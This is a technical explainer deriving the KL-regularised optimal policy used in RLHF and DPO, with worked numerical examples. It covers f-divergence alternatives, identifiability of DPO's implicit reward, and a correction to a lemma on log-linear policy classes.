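# The log-linear form of the KL-regularised optimal policy, and when DPO's implicit reward can be recovered from a policy

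## Policies, rewards and preference data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, a scoring model learns from those comparisons, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well while staying close to its earlier behaviour. The exact solution to this last optimisation step multiplies the earlier probability of each answer by an exponential of its score, then rescales the probabilities to add to one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) solves this equation for the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, showed how to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring model, and how to get a score from the trained model by comparing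 its probabilities with the earlier ones. How far the paper's subtitle is true depends on what the model can represent and on what counts as recovering the reward.

### Policies and rewards

A *prompt* x is the text that a user sends to the model, and a *response* y is the text that the model returns. A *policy* π gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x), and for any one prompt these probabilities add to one. A language model is a policy in this sense, and it may give different responses to the same prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the action is a whole response. Real models build a response piece by piece, but much of the theory treats the finished text as a single choice from a finite list. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares RLHF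 and DPO mostly in this simpler setting.

A *reward* r(x,y) is a number that scores a response y to a prompt x, with higher scores being better. The word has two meanings that are easily confused. The true reward represents whatever people's judgements depend on, and nobody observes it. A learned reward is the output of a *reward model*, a network that developers have fitted to a sample of those judgements. People who ask whether a method recovers the reward normally mean the true reward.

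### Staying close to a reference policy

A developer who had the true reward could simply choose the policy with the highest average reward, but doing this with a learned reward is risky. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the learned signal at best a proxy for the real aim and warns of over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to a fixed starting point, the *reference policy* π_ref. This is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train it to imitate good example answers.

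The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far a policy has moved from the reference. For one prompt x,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y. In words: for each response, take the log of the factor by which its probability has changed, then average those logs using the new policy's probabilities. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference policy gives each of them 0.5. A new policy that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of

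0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.193.

The logarithms are natural ones, so the unit is the nat.

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree on every response and positive otherwise. It depends on direction, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Moving from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5) gives about 0.223 nats, while the reverse move gives about 0.193. The divergence is infinite if the new policy gives positive probability to a response that the reference policy never produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore considers only policies whose responses the reference policy could also produce.

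Reward and penalty together make up the *KL-regularised objective*, which training tries to make as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ r(x,y) ] − β · E[ KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ].

The reward average is over prompts from some collection and responses drawn from π. The KL average is over the prompts alone. The positive number β is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of reward. To see what it trades off, give the first of the two responses above a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, and compare three policies:

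| Policy | Expected reward | KL in nats | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 1 | J at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the reference | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.78 | 0.61 | −0.16 |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.93 | 0.31 | −2.47 |

When β is small, the best of the three is the policy that always gives the better response. At β = 1 the moderate shift comes out ahead, and at β = 5 it is best not to move at all. (If all policies are allowed, the best one at each β is none of these three.)

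According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the penalty makes the problem well-posed. Without it, if two responses tied for the top score, every way of splitting the probability between them would give an equally good policy.

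The reward and β affect the optimal policy only through their ratio, r/β. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, therefore remove β from their analysis by dividing the objective by it and treating r/β as the reward. Doubling both the reward and β leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so someone who has the policy and the reference policy but doesn't know β cannot tell how large the rewards were.

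### Features of a reply

Much of the theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of measured properties of the prompt and response, called the *reward features* φ. Lambert contrasts two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day, one blunt and short, the other sympathetic and about twice as long. Suppose φ₁ is 1 if a reply acknowledges the user's worry and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ is the reply's length in hundreds of words. A blunt reply of 25 words has φ = (0, 0.25), and a sympathetic reply of 50 words has φ = (1, 0.5). If people value sympathy and dislike length, with weights w = (1.5, −2), the reward r = w·φ is −0.5 for the blunt reply and 0.5 for the sympathetic one.

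Li and colleagues describe this linear assumption as widely used. Nika and colleagues also make it, as do Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. In all three works, the features are fixed in advance and only the weights are unknown. Actual reward models don't quite fit this assumption. Rafailov and colleagues describe the common design as a language model with one linear layer on top that outputs a single number. The score is therefore a weighted sum of features, which are the network's last internal activations, but training normally changes these features along with the weights.

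A policy can have the same kind of structure. A *log-linear policy* has the form

π_θ(y|x) = exp(θ·ψ(x,y)) / Σ exp(θ·ψ(x,y′)),

where ψ are the *policy features*, θ is a list of weights, and the sum in the denominator runs over all responses y′ to the prompt. The name describes what happens on taking logs: log π_θ(y|x) equals θ·ψ(x,y) minus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. Raising θ·ψ by 1 for one response multiplies its odds against any other response by e, about 2.72.

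Nika and colleagues give the reward features and the policy features separate symbols and allow them to differ in number. This is sensible, because the properties people care about may not be the ones a policy can adjust. If the policy features ψ contained only length, the policy would assign the same probability to a sympathetic reply and a blunt reply of the same length, whatever the value of θ.

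### From rewards to choices

Annotators do not write down rewards. They see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one, a kind of judgement that Rafailov and colleagues say is often easier to collect than expert-written answers. Getting from choices to rewards takes an assumption about how the choices depend on the rewards. The usual assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a general model of paired comparisons:

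P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The two replies to the panicking user differ in reward by 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the sympathetic reply should win about 73 comparisons in 100. With a difference of 0, each reply should win half the comparisons, and with a difference of 2, the higher-reward reply should win about 88 in 100. Conversely, if a very large number of comparisons came out 73 to 27, the estimated reward difference would be the log of the odds, log(0.73/0.27), which is about 1.

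The Bradley–Terry model predicts annotators' choices only from the difference between the two replies' rewards, so adding 100 to both rewards would not change its predictions. More generally, Chen and colleagues state that under this model the reward is *identifiable* (the data determine it uniquely) only up to a shift that may depend on the prompt. Such a *prompt-only shift*, a term f(x) added to the reward of every response to the same prompt x, also leaves the best policy unchanged, because it changes J by the same amount for every policy.

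The model may not fit people's actual preferences. For instance, it implies that majority preferences never form a cycle, so no assignment of rewards fits if most annotators prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A.

### RLHF and DPO

Standard RLHF starts from a supervised fine-tuned model and has two stages. Developers first sample pairs of responses from that model, ask people to compare them, and fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to maximise the Bradley–Terry probability of the choices people made. They then hold the reward model fixed and train the policy to maximise the KL-regularised objective, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores each with the reward model, subtracts the KL penalty, raises the probability of responses with high net scores, and repeats. *From Approximation to Emergence*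 counts five moving parts in this procedure, including credit assignment, the problem of determining which parts of a response earned its score.

DPO replaces both stages with one loss, which developers compute from the policy's log-probabilities on the compared pairs and minimise much as they would when training a classifier. Training requires no sampling from the policy, and the *implicit reward*, β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), replaces the separate reward model. Lambert classes both methods as preference fine-tuning, which he treats as one component of current post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

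The main experiments in the original paper measured how good DPO's policies were. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's, both at a sampling temperature of zero. In a separate test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues scored the policies' output with a sentiment classifier, which served as the known true reward. These are good results for DPO as a way of training policies, but they don't show whether the implicit reward agrees with the true one on individual responses.

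### What recovering the reward can mean

People who talk about recovering the reward may have any of three standards in mind: the right ranking of the responses to a prompt, the right differences between their rewards, or the right absolute values. Take a prompt with three responses A, B and C whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and two attempts at recovering them:

| | A | B | C | Predicted chance that A beats B |
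|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Right differences, wrong absolute values | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.73 |
| Right ranking, wrong differences | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |

Picking the best of several drafts requires only their ranking. The differences between rewards matter when the reward has to predict how often people will choose one response over another, or when it is traded off against a KL penalty, since a lead of 4 justifies a much larger departure from the reference policy than a lead of 1. Absolute values matter for comparisons across prompts, such as whether the best available answer to one question is worse than a mediocre answer to another. Developers often set the absolute level by convention. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that shifted learned rewards to average zero, which is convenient for training but doesn't show where the true zero lies.

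Whether the reward can be recovered depends on the standard. Bradley–Terry comparisons cannot determine its absolute values, because adding any prompt-only shift to the reward fits them equally well. Enough comparisons of the right pairs can determine the differences, and therefore the ranking. But a policy trained on the comparisons may still fail to reproduce the differences, or even the ranking, if its policy class is too restricted to represent them.

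When is the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective log-linear in a given set of features? For a given policy, does β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) recover the reward by any of the three standards, and if so, which?

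## Any policy allowed: deriving the exponential form

Both questions begin with the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective when the developer may choose any policy at all. For a reward r and a reference policy π_ref, that policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ).

The *partition function* Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses to the prompt, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one. It depends on the prompt but not on the response.

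### Rewriting the objective

Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula in an appendix, and Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a shorter version of the same argument. (Their β is the reciprocal of Rafailov and colleagues' β.)

The objective averages over prompts. An unrestricted policy can treat each prompt independently of the others, so it maximises the average by doing as well as possible on each prompt separately. Take a single prompt, then, and leave x out of the notation:

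J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ].

Since r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = β · Σ π(y) · log( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ).

By the definition of π*, the product π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) is Z·π*(y). Substitute this and take log Z out of the sum, which is possible because the probabilities π(y) add to one:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

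The first term does not depend on π. The choice of policy therefore matters only through the second term, which is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise. To see why, use the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*(y)/π(y) and summing over the responses that π can produce gives

−KL(π ‖ π*) = Σ π(y) · log( π*(y)/π(y) ) ≤ Σ ( π*(y) − π(y) ) ≤ 0,

and both inequalities are equalities only if the two policies agree everywhere. This is Gibbs' inequality. It follows that no policy scores above β·log Z and that π* alone reaches it.

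The identity also shows that any other policy π scores exactly β·KL(π‖π*) below the optimum. Dandapanthula and colleagues use this gap to measure how much a developer loses by training on an imperfect reward. The identity also completes the earlier table for two equally likely responses with rewards 1 and 0. At β = 1, the optimal policy is about (0.731, 0.269) and scores 0.620. The policy (0.8, 0.2) has a divergence of 0.013 from this optimum, so it scores 0.607, shown as 0.61 in the table.

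### What the proof assumes

The first assumption is that β is positive. At β = 0 the formula divides by zero, and the best policy is not unique if responses tie for the highest reward. A negative β would reward the policy for moving away from the reference. The identity would still hold, but the term −β·KL(π‖π*) would be zero at π* and positive for every other policy, so π* would be the worst policy.

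Z must also be finite. It always is when there are finitely many possible responses and every reward is finite. Dandapanthula and colleagues ensure this by considering only texts of bounded length over a finite vocabulary. Without a length limit, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose there is one possible response of each length n = 1, 2, 3, ..., the reference policy produces it with probability 1/2ⁿ, and its reward is n. Then Z is the sum of (exp(1/β)/2)ⁿ over all n, which is finite only if β exceeds 1/log 2, or about 1.44. At β = 2 there is an optimal policy, and its average length is about 5.7, compared with 2 for the reference. At β = 1 there is no optimal policy, because a policy that always produces length n scores n − n·log 2, or about 0.31n, so a longer response always does better. Capping the reward at some r_max also keeps Z finite, because Z then cannot exceed exp(r_max/β).

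The proof also assumes a free choice of policy. Rafailov and colleagues state the result for "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning that the probabilities can take any values that add to one. A real network has a fixed architecture and may be unable to represent π*. The identity still holds for every policy the network can represent, so the best of these is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits this equivalence to a method called EXO, but it already appears in the second-to-last step of Rafailov and colleagues' derivation. The best representable policy need not have the exponential form, and there may be more than one. A restricted policy may also have to do worse on one prompt to do better on another, since changing its parameters can affect both.

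A policy must give zero probability to any response that the reference policy never produces, because otherwise the divergence would be infinite. The formula satisfies this requirement, since zero times any exponential is zero. The reward of such a response therefore has no effect on π*, however large it is. Every response that the reference policy can produce has some probability under π*, however low its reward, as long as that reward is finite.

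The optimal policy is unique only on prompts that occur in the collection over which the objective averages. Behaviour on any other prompt doesn't affect the objective, so every policy is equally good there.

Any policy π that gives nonzero probability to exactly the same responses as the reference policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, r = β·log(π/π_ref). With this reward, π_ref·exp(r/β) equals π and Z is 1, so the optimal policy is π itself. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to justify treating a policy's log-ratios as scores. But because the fact holds even for policies that behave badly, it is no evidence that people share a policy's implicit reward.

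### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the response with the highest reward is the least likely.

At β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of its reward gives

- A: 0.5 · 1 = 0.500
- B: 0.3 · 2.718 = 0.815
- C: 0.2 · 7.389 = 1.478

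These add to Z = 2.793, and dividing by Z gives about (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). At β = 0.5 the exponents double, so the three products are 0.5, 2.217 and 10.920. The optimal policy is then about (0.037, 0.163, 0.801). The table also includes results for a much stronger and a much weaker penalty.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference, in nats | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
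| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.762 | 0.003 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.764 | 0.915 | 1.306 |
| 0.1 | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.000 | 1.609 | 1.839 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy is a compromise between staying with the reference policy and always giving response C, and its score of 1.027 is higher than either of theirs. The reference policy scores 0.7, its expected reward. Always giving response C earns the full reward of 2 but has a divergence of log 5, or 1.609, so it scores 0.391.

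B's reward is above the reference policy's average of 0.7, yet at β = 1 its probability falls slightly, from 0.3 to 0.292. Dividing the formula by π_ref shows that a response gains probability only if exp(r/β) > Z, or equivalently, if its reward is greater than β·log Z. This threshold is the optimal value of J, shown in the last column. B gains probability at β = 10, where the threshold is 0.731, but loses it at β = 1, where the threshold is 1.027, slightly above B's reward. As the penalty weakens, the threshold rises towards the highest available reward, and eventually every response except the best loses probability.

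Comparing two responses removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β ).

The reference policy's odds of C against A are 0.2 to 0.5, or 0.4. At β = 1, the reward difference of 2 multiplies these odds by e², which gives 2.96. Raising B's reward would lower the probabilities of A and C in the same proportion, so these odds would not change. Adding a term that depends only on the prompt to every reward leaves the reward differences unchanged, so it changes Z but not the policy.

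Z is easy to compute with three responses, but not for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments from which the model builds text), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of exactly 20 tokens, and computing Z requires a reward for each of them. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation, which makes the formula hard to use directly. A developer who knows the optimal policy up to a constant still has to train a network that samples from it.

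### Very large and very small β

As β grows, r/β approaches zero for every response, the exponentials approach 1, and π* approaches the reference policy. The approach is gradual. For large β,

π*(y) ≈ π_ref(y) · ( 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β ),

where r̄ is the average reward under the reference policy. In the example r̄ is 0.7, so at β = 10 this gives (0.465, 0.309, 0.226), very close to the exact values. Under a strong penalty, then, a response gains or loses probability roughly in proportion to how far its reward is from the average.

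The odds of C against B are 0.67·exp(1/β), so they grow as β approaches zero, from about 1.8 at β = 1 to nearly 15,000 at β = 0.1. In the limit, all the probability goes to the best response that the reference policy can produce, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. The KL divergence approaches a finite limit, log 5, because the reference policy gives C a probability of one fifth.

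When several responses tie for the highest reward, even a vanishingly small penalty makes them share the probability in the same proportions as under the reference policy. If B also had a reward of 2, the limit would be (0, 0.6, 0.4).

### Why the reward appears as a logarithm

Taking logs of the formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The first term on the right is DPO's implicit reward, and the second is the same for every response to the prompt. The logarithm comes from the KL penalty, and a different measure of distance from the reference policy would replace it with a different function.

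Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, work this out for a large family of measures called *f-divergences*. Write u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) for the factor by which the probability of a response has changed, and assume that the reference policy gives every response some probability. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) under the reference policy,

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · f( u(y) ),

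where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The task is to maximise Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·D_f(π, π_ref), with probabilities that add to one and are not negative.

The solution follows from the marginal value of probability. Adding a tiny amount ε to π(y) raises the expected reward by ε·r(y). It raises u(y) by ε/π_ref(y) and therefore raises the penalty by ε·β·f′(u(y)), because the π_ref(y) in the sum cancels the one in the denominator. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain. The net marginal value r(y) − β·f′(u(y)) must therefore be the same number for all responses with positive probability. Calling that number c(x) gives the interior condition,

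r(x,y) = β · f′( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + c(x).

The KL penalty in J is the *reverse KL* divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), for which f(u) = u·log u. The derivative of f is log u + 1, which is where the logarithm comes from. Swapping the two policies gives the *forward KL* divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), and using f(u) = (u − 1)² gives the *chi-squared* divergence.

| Penalty | f(u) | f′(u) | Reward of a response with positive probability |
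|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u·log u | log u + 1 | β·log u + constant |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −β/u + constant |
| Chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² | u − 1 | β·u + constant |

The factor of ½ in the last row follows Huang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues leave it out, which doubles the penalty. With the ½, all three functions have the same curvature at u = 1, so a given β has nearly the same effect under each penalty as long as the policy stays close to the reference.

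Within this family, only reverse KL produces a logarithm. If f′(u) = a·log u + b, then integrating and using f(1) = 0 gives f(u) = a·u·log u + (b − a)·(u − 1). The last term averages to zero under the reference policy because the average of u is always 1, which leaves reverse KL multiplied by a. For example, f′(u) = 2·log u gives twice the reverse KL.

The constant c(x) belongs inside the inverse of f′, as in the interior condition and the version that Wang and colleagues prove in their appendix. In their main text, they first write the optimal policy as π_ref times the inverse of f′ at r/β, divided by a normalising constant. This is correct for reverse KL, where the inverse of f′ is an exponential, so subtracting a constant inside it is the same as dividing by a constant outside it. It is wrong for other penalties. With forward KL, it would require dividing by the reward, which is impossible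 for response A, whose reward is 0.

For forward KL, solving the condition for the policy gives

π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / ( c(x) − r(x,y) ),

where c(x) is larger than every reward and takes whatever value makes the probabilities add to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives this solution in the course of extending both KL penalties to several reference policies. Usually c(x) has no neat formula, but it is easy to find numerically. In the three-response example at β = 1 it is about 2.353.

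For chi-squared the solution is π_ref(y|x)·(1 + (r(x,y) − c(x))/β), or zero where that expression is negative. The three penalties lead to noticeably different policies on the same rewards:

| Penalty | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | (0.037, 0.163, 0.801) |
| Forward KL | (0.212, 0.222, 0.566) | (0.117, 0.132, 0.750) |
| Chi-squared | (0.150, 0.390, 0.460) | (0, 0.360, 0.640) |

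Forward KL gives poor responses much more probability. At β = 0.1 it gives A a probability of about 0.025, while reverse KL gives A about five in a billion. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Reverse KL had the highest alignment accuracy, 67.2%, and the least varied responses, with an entropy of 12.25. Forward KL had an accuracy of 54.3% and an entropy of 13.01. The choice of penalty therefore has practical consequences, though one model and one dataset can't show how large they usually are.

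It matters just as much when recovering a reward from a policy. Applying DPO's logarithm by mistake to the chi-squared optimum at β = 1 gives log-ratios of −1.20, 0.26 and 0.83. These rank the responses correctly, because f′ and the logarithm are both increasing, but the gaps between them are 1.47 and 0.57, while the true gaps are both 1.

### Responses that end with zero probability

The interior condition applies only to responses with positive probability. When the optimum gives a response no probability at all, there is nothing left to take away, so the argument works in one direction only: adding a little probability to that response must not help. This gives

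r(x,y) ≤ β · f′(0) + c(x).

Wang and colleagues' proof adds a non-negative multiplier α(y) for each response, which gives r = β·f′(u) + c − α. The multiplier must be zero whenever π(y) is positive. When π(y) is zero, α(y) can also be positive, so we know only that r ≤ β·f′(u) + c.

For example, the chi-squared optimum at β = 0.5 is the policy (0, 0.36, 0.64), with c = 0.9 and f′(0) = −1. This implies only that the reward of A is at most 0.4. The true value is 0, but −3 or −1,000 would have led to the same policy, so the policy gives only a lower bound on how much better B is than A. It does determine how much better C is than B, because their rewards differ by exactly β times the difference in their ratios, 0.5·(3.2 − 1.2) = 1.

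Under reverse KL, the optimal policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. As u approaches zero, log u falls without limit, so the penalty for adding a little probability is always low enough, relative to the reward, to make adding it worthwhile. Forward KL has the same property, since −1/u also falls without limit. Wang and colleagues express this property as the requirement that 0 lie outside the domain of f′, and they prove that the reward equation then holds for every response, provided that f′ is also invertible. Chi-squared fails the requirement because its f′(0) is finite.

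Total variation, with f(u) = ½|u − 1|, fails on both counts. The penalty is β for each unit of probability moved from one response to another. If a single response has the highest reward, the optimal policy gives it all the probability from responses whose rewards are more than β lower, and leaves the other responses' probabilities unchanged. In the example with β = 1.5, the optimal policy is (0, 0.3, 0.7), and small changes to any of the rewards would not change it.

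Huang and colleagues wanted the stronger penalty of chi-squared and a reward equation that holds everywhere. They add the chi-squared and KL penalties to get f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u·log u, so f′(u) = u + log u. The logarithm again keeps every response's probability above zero, however small the positive weight on the KL part. At β = 0.5, with equal weights, the optimum for the example is about (0.173, 0.345, 0.482). A smaller KL weight would bring the first probability closer to zero, but it would stay positive. Their training method, χPO, is DPO with u + log u in place of log u, apart from some clipping of extreme values.

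They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to protect against errors in the reward. When rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL-regularised optimum can multiply a response's probability by a factor on the order of exp(R/β), while the mixed penalty keeps the factor to the order of 1 + R/β. One of their examples has four responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4. The first is safe, with a reward of ½. The two rare responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, but the estimated reward swaps them because the comparison data contain neither response. At β = 0.2, the KL optimum for the estimated reward gives the rare response with a true reward of 0 a probability of 0.53. The mixed penalty reduces this to 0.15 and leaves the safe response with about 0.70.

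This is a serious objection to the KL penalty as a safeguard, but not to the exponential formula, which correctly describes the best policy for whatever reward the developer supplies, even a wrong one.

### Where the formula came from

The same result appeared earlier in statistical mechanics, as Gibbs' variational principle. For a physical system whose states each have an energy, the distribution that minimises average energy minus temperature times entropy gives each state a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). This is the formula for π* if reward is negative energy, β is temperature and the reference policy is uniform over n responses, because the KL divergence is then log n minus the entropy.

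Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan gave a general version for an arbitrary reference distribution in the 1970s, in their work on the probabilities of rare events. In the notation of a single prompt, their variational formula is

β · log Z = max over π of ( Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ),

which is the maximum value found above.

In the 2000s, Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov developed a form of control theory now often called KL control. It penalises the controller for pushing a system away from how it would move by itself, and in Todorov's version the penalty is a KL divergence. The best controlled motion is then the system's uncontrolled motion reweighted by an exponential of the cost still to come. Relative entropy policy search, which Jan Peters, Katharina Mülling and Yasemin Altün proposed in 2010, reached a similar exponential reweighting from a slightly different problem. It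 sets a hard limit on how far each update may move, and the multiplier on that limit takes the place of β.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the formula to earlier work, including Peters and Schaal's 2007 reward-weighted regression. They attribute the KL-regularised objective for sequence models to work by Jaques and colleagues from 2017 onwards. Rafailov and colleagues then substituted the formula into a model of preferences, which was their own contribution.

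In 2022, Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley argued that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is better understood as Bayesian inference. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, π* is the posterior, and Z is the normalising constant. Maximising J is then variational inference, which searches for the distribution closest to a posterior that takes too much computation to calculate directly.

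A filtering procedure illustrates this reading. It draws a response from the reference policy and keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward; otherwise it draws again. In the three-response example at β = 1, it keeps A 13.5% of the time, B 36.8% of the time and C always. About 38% of draws are kept, and the kept responses are A, B and C in the proportions 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

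## Linear rewards: when the optimum belongs to a log-linear class

Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = w·φ. Substituting this into the exponential formula and taking logs gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + w·φ(x,y)/β − log Z(x).

The reward enters as a weighted sum of features with weights w/β. Any policy can serve as the reference, so log π_ref need not depend on the features in any particular way.

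It is tempting to read the equation as proof that the optimal policy is log-linear, but it supports only a weaker claim. The *tilted family* consists of the policies proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(θ·φ(x,y)), one for each list of weights θ. With a linear reward, the optimum always belongs to this family, at θ = w/β, whatever the reference policy is. The formula for a log-linear policy, by contrast, contains no reference policy. The optimum is log-linear in ψ only if some weights θ* and some prompt-only term c(x) satisfy

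log π_ref(y|x) + w·φ(x,y)/β = θ*·ψ(x,y) + c(x)

for every prompt and every response.

### Two reference policies

The earlier responses A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, can be described by a single feature φ with values 0, 1 and 2, so w = 1. We set β = 1 and use the same feature for the policy, so ψ = φ. Under a log-linear policy, the probability then changes by the same factor, exp(θ), from A to B and from B to C.

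The reference policy (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) is log-linear because each probability is half the previous one. Its weight is θ_ref = −log 2 ≈ −0.693. The reward multiplies both ratios between successive probabilities by e, which adds 1 to the weight. The optimum is therefore log-linear too, with θ* ≈ 0.307 and probabilities of about (0.238, 0.323, 0.439).

The reference policy in the earlier example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), is not log-linear in this feature, because the ratio of successive probabilities is 0.6 from A to B and 0.667 from B to C. The optimum, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), has ratios of 1.63 and 1.81, so no single θ produces it. Changing w or β would not make the ratios equal, because the reward always multiplies both by the same amount.

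In this case the best log-linear policy comes close. It has θ ≈ 0.55 and probabilities of (0.174, 0.302, 0.524). But its implicit reward puts B ahead of A by 1.06 and C ahead of B by 0.96, when both gaps should be 1. The true optimum, which belongs to the tilted family, gives both gaps exactly. (DPO can go much further wrong when its policy class is too small, as a later example shows.)

One repair is to add log π_ref to the policy features. With ψ = (φ, log π_ref), the weights (w/β, 1) give the optimum exactly, provided that the reference policy gives every response positive probability. If it gives some responses zero probability, neither it nor the optimum can be log-linear, because a log-linear policy gives every response positive probability.

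### When the policy features are rich enough

In Lemma 4.1, Nika and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear in φ, that the reference policy is log-linear in ψ, and that the column space of the reward feature matrix Φ lies within that of the policy feature matrix Ψ. They conclude that these conditions are sufficient for some log-linear policy to maximise the KL-regularised objective, and that this policy's implicit reward equals the true reward minus β·log Z(x).

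The assumption about column spaces cannot be right as worded. Both matrices have one row per feature and one column per prompt–response pair, so their column spaces contain vectors with one entry per feature. If the two sets of features differ in number, neither column space can contain the other. If they have the same number of features, and the features in each set are linearly independent, both column spaces are the whole space and the assumption holds even if the two sets are unrelated. For example, if the three responses A, B and C have reward feature (0, 1, 2), policy feature (0, 1, 0) and a uniform reference policy, the column spaces are identical. But the optimum at w = β = 1, which is about (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), is not log-linear in ψ, because every policy that is log-linear in ψ gives A and C the same probability.

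The appendix proof shows what the lemma needs. It reduces the problem to solving

Ψᵀ(θ* − θ_ref) = Φᵀw,

and this has a solution for every w exactly when the *row* space of Φ lies within the row space of Ψ. (Column spaces would be correct if the matrices were transposed, so this is probably a slip of notation.) A row of Φ lists the values of one reward feature across all prompts and responses. The condition is therefore that each reward feature is a weighted sum of policy features, or φ = Mψ for some matrix M. The optimal weights are then

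θ* = θ_ref + Mᵀw/β.

The printed proof leaves out the 1/β, which changes the value of θ* but not whether it exists.

The corrected condition is still slightly stronger than necessary. A reward feature that depends only on the prompt, such as the prompt's length, need not be among the policy features, because it cannot affect the choice between responses. The reward can also happen to cancel the part of log π_ref that the policy features cannot express. With the reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), lowering the reward of C from 2 to about 1.895 would make the optimum log-linear at β = 1. Such a cancellation works at only one value of β. If the optimum is log-linear at two different values, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the reward must be a weighted sum of policy features plus a prompt-only term, and log π_ref must then have the same form. A developer who plans to tune β should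 therefore check both the reward and log π_ref.

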